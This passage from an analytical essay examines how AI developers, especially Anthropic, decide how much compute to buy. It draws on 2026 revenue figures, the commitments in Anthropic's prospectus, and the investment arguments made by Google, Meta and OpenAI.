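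Amodei added that nobody could produce $10 trillion of compute by mid-2027, and a developer that ordered it would go bankrupt if the geniuses arrived in mid-2028 instead. When Patel pressed him about 2029, he said the industry as a whole was already building at the pace Patel wanted. He estimated that it would add 10–15 gigawatts of capacity in 2026 and that the figure would roughly triple each year, to about 300 gigawatts in 2029. At $10–15 billion a year per gigawatt, that comes to $3–4.5 trillion a year.

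Slow adoption by customers doesn't fully answer Patel, because a developer could use the geniuses itself. Amodei needs the logarithmic returns for that part of his case, and the public evidence for them comes from curves that hold the training method fixed. Those curves leave out the better methods that a million AI researchers might find. But better research doesn't itself bring in the revenue to pay for electricity. A developer that depends on next year's revenue can expect very capable AI by 2027 and still be right not to risk bankruptcy on that date.

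That makes Anthropic's orders hard to interpret. Someone who expects the technology within two years and revenue some years later might place a similar order to someone who expects slower technology and faster revenue. Patel similarly said that Amodei's purchases would suit someone who thought trillions in revenue were ten years away. Amodei rejected that view and said he found it hard to see how AI revenue would not reach trillions of dollars before 2030.

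### A year of errors in both directions

Tenfold growth a year is equivalent to 78% growth a quarter. Anthropic's revenue grew much faster than that in the first half of 2026 and much more slowly in the third quarter. The second- and third-quarter figures come from Nolan (2026), *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, and the first-quarter revenue comes from Understanding AI (2026), *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong*. First-quarter growth is an estimate based on totals for 2025.

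| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Growth over the previous quarter | The same pace for a full year |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7 billion | About 130% | Nearly 30-fold |
| Second | $11.6 billion | 144% | 36-fold |
| Third | $17.0 billion | 47% | 4.6-fold |

Amodei gave an even higher figure in May, according to the French technology site Clubic, saying that revenue and usage had grown at an annualised rate of about 80-fold in the first quarter, while Anthropic had planned its capacity for tenfold growth. Growth within a quarter can be faster than growth between quarterly totals, because those totals smooth out changes within each quarter.

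Anthropic bought more compute as demand rose. InterCapital's *Meet the father of Claude* describes three large contracts from the spring: up to 5 gigawatts of Amazon's Trainium chips, about 3.5 gigawatts of Google's TPUs between 2027 and 2031, and $1.25 billion a month for SpaceX's Colossus data centres. By autumn, the SpaceX payments had risen to about $3.1 billion a month, according to Hindustan Times' *Don't expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon* (2026).

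Monthly revenue growth then fell from 88% in February to 4% in September, according to a calculation by Henry Blodget, a former Wall Street analyst, reported in The Irish Times' *The story of AI giant Anthropic in three numbers* (2026). A planner who had extended the second quarter's growth would have expected about $28 billion in the third quarter and received 40% less. In percentage terms, that is twice the shortfall in Amodei's $800 billion example, and it took three months to appear.

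At the end of October, Anthropic's revenue was ahead of the tenfold forecast. Rzeczpospolita's *Nvidia, Microsoft i Google stawiają na Anthropica. Nadchodzi gigantyczny debiut na giełdzie* reports that annualised revenue was then about $81 billion, up $10 billion from September. Steady tenfold growth from $10 billion at the start of the year would have produced about $68 billion. But over the last few months, revenue had grown much more slowly than forecast, so someone deciding on a 2028 data centre would have seen a very different trend in September than in April.

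The reason for the slowdown matters for the next order. Anthropic said in its amended filing that customers had consistently wanted more compute than it had, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026). If so, the supply of chips partly limited its revenue, and demand may have grown faster than sales. But Anthropic also cut its prices, which cost it about $600 million between the second and third quarters, according to Nolan. A company that can't meet demand has little reason to cut prices unless rivals force it to or its models have become cheaper to run. Hindustan Times points to competition from OpenAI's programming tool, and to customers that limited their engineers' spending or built their own alternatives. Anthropic also mentioned seasonal effects. These explanations can all be partly true, but they imply different levels of demand in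 2028.

### What running short cost

In Amodei's simplified model, a developer that buys too little compute makes a larger profit. Anthropic, however, went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to an operating loss of $567 million in the third. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that the company attributed the change mainly to $5.0 billion of compute rented under short-term commitments, at a significantly higher price than its long-term contracts, and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. Without the donation charges, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

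Short-term compute made up about half of the $9.9 billion that Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure that quarter. Being able to rent late is valuable even at a high price, because it limits the loss from ordering too little. In the newsvendor example, a developer that could always rent missing capacity at twice the advance price should order only enough for its median forecast, instead of a third more. But short-term capacity may not be available when every developer wants it.

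The public claims about returns to compute in Anthropic's filing mostly concern revenue. The company emphasises that its compute spending fell from 251% of sales in early 2025 to 48% in the second quarter of 2026, Hindustan Times reports. Revenue per dollar of compute was about $2.10 in that quarter and about $1.70 in the third. Between the two quarters, compute spending rose by roughly $4.3 billion and revenue by $5.4 billion, so each additional dollar of compute came with about $1.25 of additional revenue.

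An investor could use this ratio to judge how efficiently Anthropic ran its business, but not how much better a model trained with ten times the compute would be. It could mislead in either direction. Some of the extra compute went into models Anthropic had not yet released, whose revenue will come later, and some of the extra spending reflected higher prices rather than more chips. The ratio also doesn't separate compute for customers from compute for training.

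### What Anthropic has signed

On 26 October, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus a company must file before selling shares to the American public. Anthropic left the total of its commitments blank, so journalists added up the individual contracts. The totals in Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*, Kahn's *Anthropic is on the hook for billions in compute* (2026) and IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) differ by hundreds of billions of dollars because they count different things. The blogger Zvi also quotes the Wall Street Journal's figure and gives a higher one of his own.

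| Total | What it counts | Given by |
|---|---|---|
| At least $417 billion | Rent for chips and servers that Anthropic has agreed to since late 2025 and owes regardless of business conditions | Yeni Şafak |
| About $450 billion | Cloud agreements over seven to ten years, most of which Anthropic can't cancel | Wall Street Journal, in Zvi |
| At least $475 billion | Cloud purchases from its main suppliers | Kahn |
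| At least $518 billion | Spending over a decade in an earlier, confidential prospectus, about 80% of it fixed | Reuters, in IBTimes UK |
| Up to $750 billion | Cloud purchases plus leases of chips | Kahn |
| About $800 billion | Compute commitments overall | Zvi |
| Up to $807 billion | Commitments and potential spending on different terms | MarketWatch, in IBTimes UK |

Anthropic supplied the missing figure on 2 November. Its purchase commitments and leases, including some signed after the end of September, came to about $895.4 billion, almost all for compute and infrastructure, according to Rijo. The commitment to Google's cloud alone had risen from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion since the first filing a week earlier.

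Of the $895.4 billion, about $213.8 billion belongs to contracts that Anthropic can terminate or that depend on conditions not yet met, according to *Anthropic's Amended S-1* (2026) by the investment firm AdValorem. That leaves roughly $680 billion. Anthropic also expects to pay perhaps another $150–175 billion under arrangements without fixed amounts, which it left out of the $895.4 billion, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026). The terms of a contract can greatly change how much Anthropic is bound to pay. The SpaceX contract runs into 2029 at $3.1 billion a month, but from early 2027 Anthropic can leave with 90 days' notice.

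The payments also stretch over nearly two decades. Anthropic expects $69.8 billion to come due in the twelve months after September 2026, and $447.5 billion of the total to come due before the end of 2030. Nearly all the rest falls between 2031 and 2045, at an average of about $30 billion a year.

### Whether Anthropic followed its own argument

In February Amodei said he would plan for hundreds of billions in revenue, not trillions. Anthropic's contracts are consistent with that. The hypothetical order he described for continued tenfold revenue growth was $5 trillion over five years, more than five times the total value of the contracts Anthropic has signed.

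On the tenfold path, Anthropic's revenue from October 2026 to September 2027 would be about $220 billion. If it spent the same 58% of revenue on compute as in the third quarter, it would need about $128 billion of compute. It has committed to $69.8 billion for that period. The comparison is rough, because payments may not fall in the same months as the compute, and Anthropic can rent more at short notice. But the gap is consistent with Amodei's statement that his purchases would not capture the full tenfold growth.

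Anthropic could also survive a bad year. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, nearly twice the commitments due over the following year. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), Anthropic's November share sale raised $81.3 billion, and a private sale to suppliers and other partners brought the total to $107.3 billion, though existing shareholders keep the proceeds from the shares they sold.

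The commitments already signed are harder to support in later years, averaging about $116 billion a year from October 2027 to the end of 2030. At the third quarter's ratio of compute to revenue, Anthropic would need about $200 billion of revenue a year to support them, or two and a half times its October rate of $81 billion. Revenue growth of about 40% a year would be enough, which is far slower than Anthropic has ever grown. The existing contracts therefore don't require a "country of geniuses", but they do require continued growth, because the commitments would exceed the company's entire revenue if it stayed at $81 billion.

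Anthropic's customers have promised little in return. About 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by use, and many can cut back or leave with little notice, according to Kahn. As of June, customers had contracted for about $10.8 billion of services not yet delivered, or 1.2% of what Anthropic has promised its suppliers. Anthropic has begun offering lower prices to customers that commit to a minimum for several years, which moves a little of the forecasting risk onto them.

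### The argument that underinvesting is worse

Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and its parent company Alphabet, told investors in July 2024 that the risk of underinvesting was dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting. He said Google could use any excess infrastructure elsewhere in its business. Mark Zuckerberg made a similar argument about Meta in September 2025. He said that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that building too slowly and being unprepared when superintelligence (AI that far surpasses people) arrived would be worse.

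Neither argument requires a confident forecast. If building too early would waste $200 billion and being late would cost $800 billion (a figure invented for this example), building early is the better bet when the chance of needing the capacity is above 20%. A company could therefore spend the money while believing it will probably be wasted, so an outsider who sees the data centre learns only that the company puts the chance of needing it above some threshold.

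Pichai and Amodei could have the same forecast for AI and still order different amounts of compute. Google earns enough from advertising and cloud services to survive a large mistake, and it has other uses for spare servers. Anthropic earns almost all its revenue from AI models. Given the same forecast, Google should order more relative to its AI revenue, as the developer with large reserves could in the earlier examples.

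OpenAI made its commitments without an older business to support them. In January 2025, it and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on American data centres over four years. By that November, Altman put OpenAI's commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years, when its annualised revenue was around $20 billion. He argued that OpenAI was more likely to have too little compute than too much, and that too little would be worse, because a shortage was already limiting what customers could use. The commitments were about 70 times annual revenue, compared with 11 times for Anthropic in the autumn of 2026. Some of OpenAI's agreements were not yet binding, so this comparison overstates the difference between the two companies.

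After first-quarter results in 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned a combined capital spend of about $725 billion for the year, up 77% from $410 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. Fortune and SiliconANGLE reported in July that Amazon had since raised its plan to about $220 billion and Alphabet to between $195 billion and $205 billion. These totals include spending unrelated to AI, such as Amazon's warehouses.

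Even these companies can no longer fund their AI spending from spare cash alone. Google announced plans to raise $80 billion for its AI expansion, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). The credit-rating agency Moody's estimated the five largest cloud companies' off-balance-sheet commitments at $2.8 trillion, The Irish Times reports. Pichai's argument weakens as more of the money comes from investors and lenders, because a mistake would then do more than reduce Google's profits.

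### Other reasons to buy

The simplest reason to buy chips in 2026 was to serve existing customers. A developer with more customers than it can serve can justify a larger order even if it expects its next model to be no better than the last. Anthropic's main contracts fit this pattern. They followed a surge in revenue early in the year, when the company was spending more and more on short-term capacity that long-term contracts could replace at lower cost. Its orders may reflect sales of Claude Code more than a prediction for its next training run.

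A company's ability to raise money also affects how much compute it orders. Investors valued Anthropic at about $1.1 trillion when it set the price of its shares, or $1.5 trillion including shares it has yet to issue. At that valuation, it could raise tens of billions of dollars by selling a small stake. Some suppliers were also helping to finance their own sales. Broadcom, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that agreed to buy $26 billion of Anthropic's shares privately. A supplier can accept a lower expected return on the shares if the money comes back to it as orders.

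Suppliers may also take on part of the risk that equipment loses its value. *Anthropic's S-1*, published by Augment, a marketplace for private shares, describes a reported plan for investors to lend about $36 billion to a separate company, which would buy Google's TPU chips and lease them to Anthropic. Broadcom, which helps make the chips, would support their resale value for the safest group of lenders. Augment found no public confirmation that the deal had closed. If the deal works as described, Anthropic can use the chips without risking its own money on their value in five years.

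A developer can sometimes recover the cost of capacity by renting it to a rival, as SpaceX does with Anthropic. xAI, now part of SpaceX, built Colossus to train its own Grok models. Renting it to Anthropic brings in $3.1 billion a month, or about $37 billion a year. This option reduces the risk of buying too much compute only while other developers are short of it, since Anthropic could leave if demand weakened.

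These links also mean that the industry's spending reflects fewer independent forecasts than it appears to. The $2.8 trillion that Moody's counted includes data centres that cloud companies will rent to Anthropic, and Anthropic's $895.4 billion includes that rent, so adding the two figures would count some of the same buildings and chips twice. Google is Anthropic's supplier, shareholder, reseller and competitor, so when both companies increase their commitments, they may be relying on the same forecast of demand for Claude.

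Competition could explain much of what remains. According to Zvi's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic's central plan is to have AI improve AI, and it expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. That gives Anthropic a reason to order compute early even if its own scaling curves are uncertain.

How a company changes its orders after a surprise is more informative than their total size. Anthropic kept signing contracts after growth had slowed to 47% a quarter, including some in October. Its managers, who knew more about demand than outsiders did, evidently didn't think it was about to stop growing. But Anthropic could use the extra capacity to serve customers, replace expensive rented chips or train a larger model, and outsiders can't tell from the contracts how it will divide the capacity among them.
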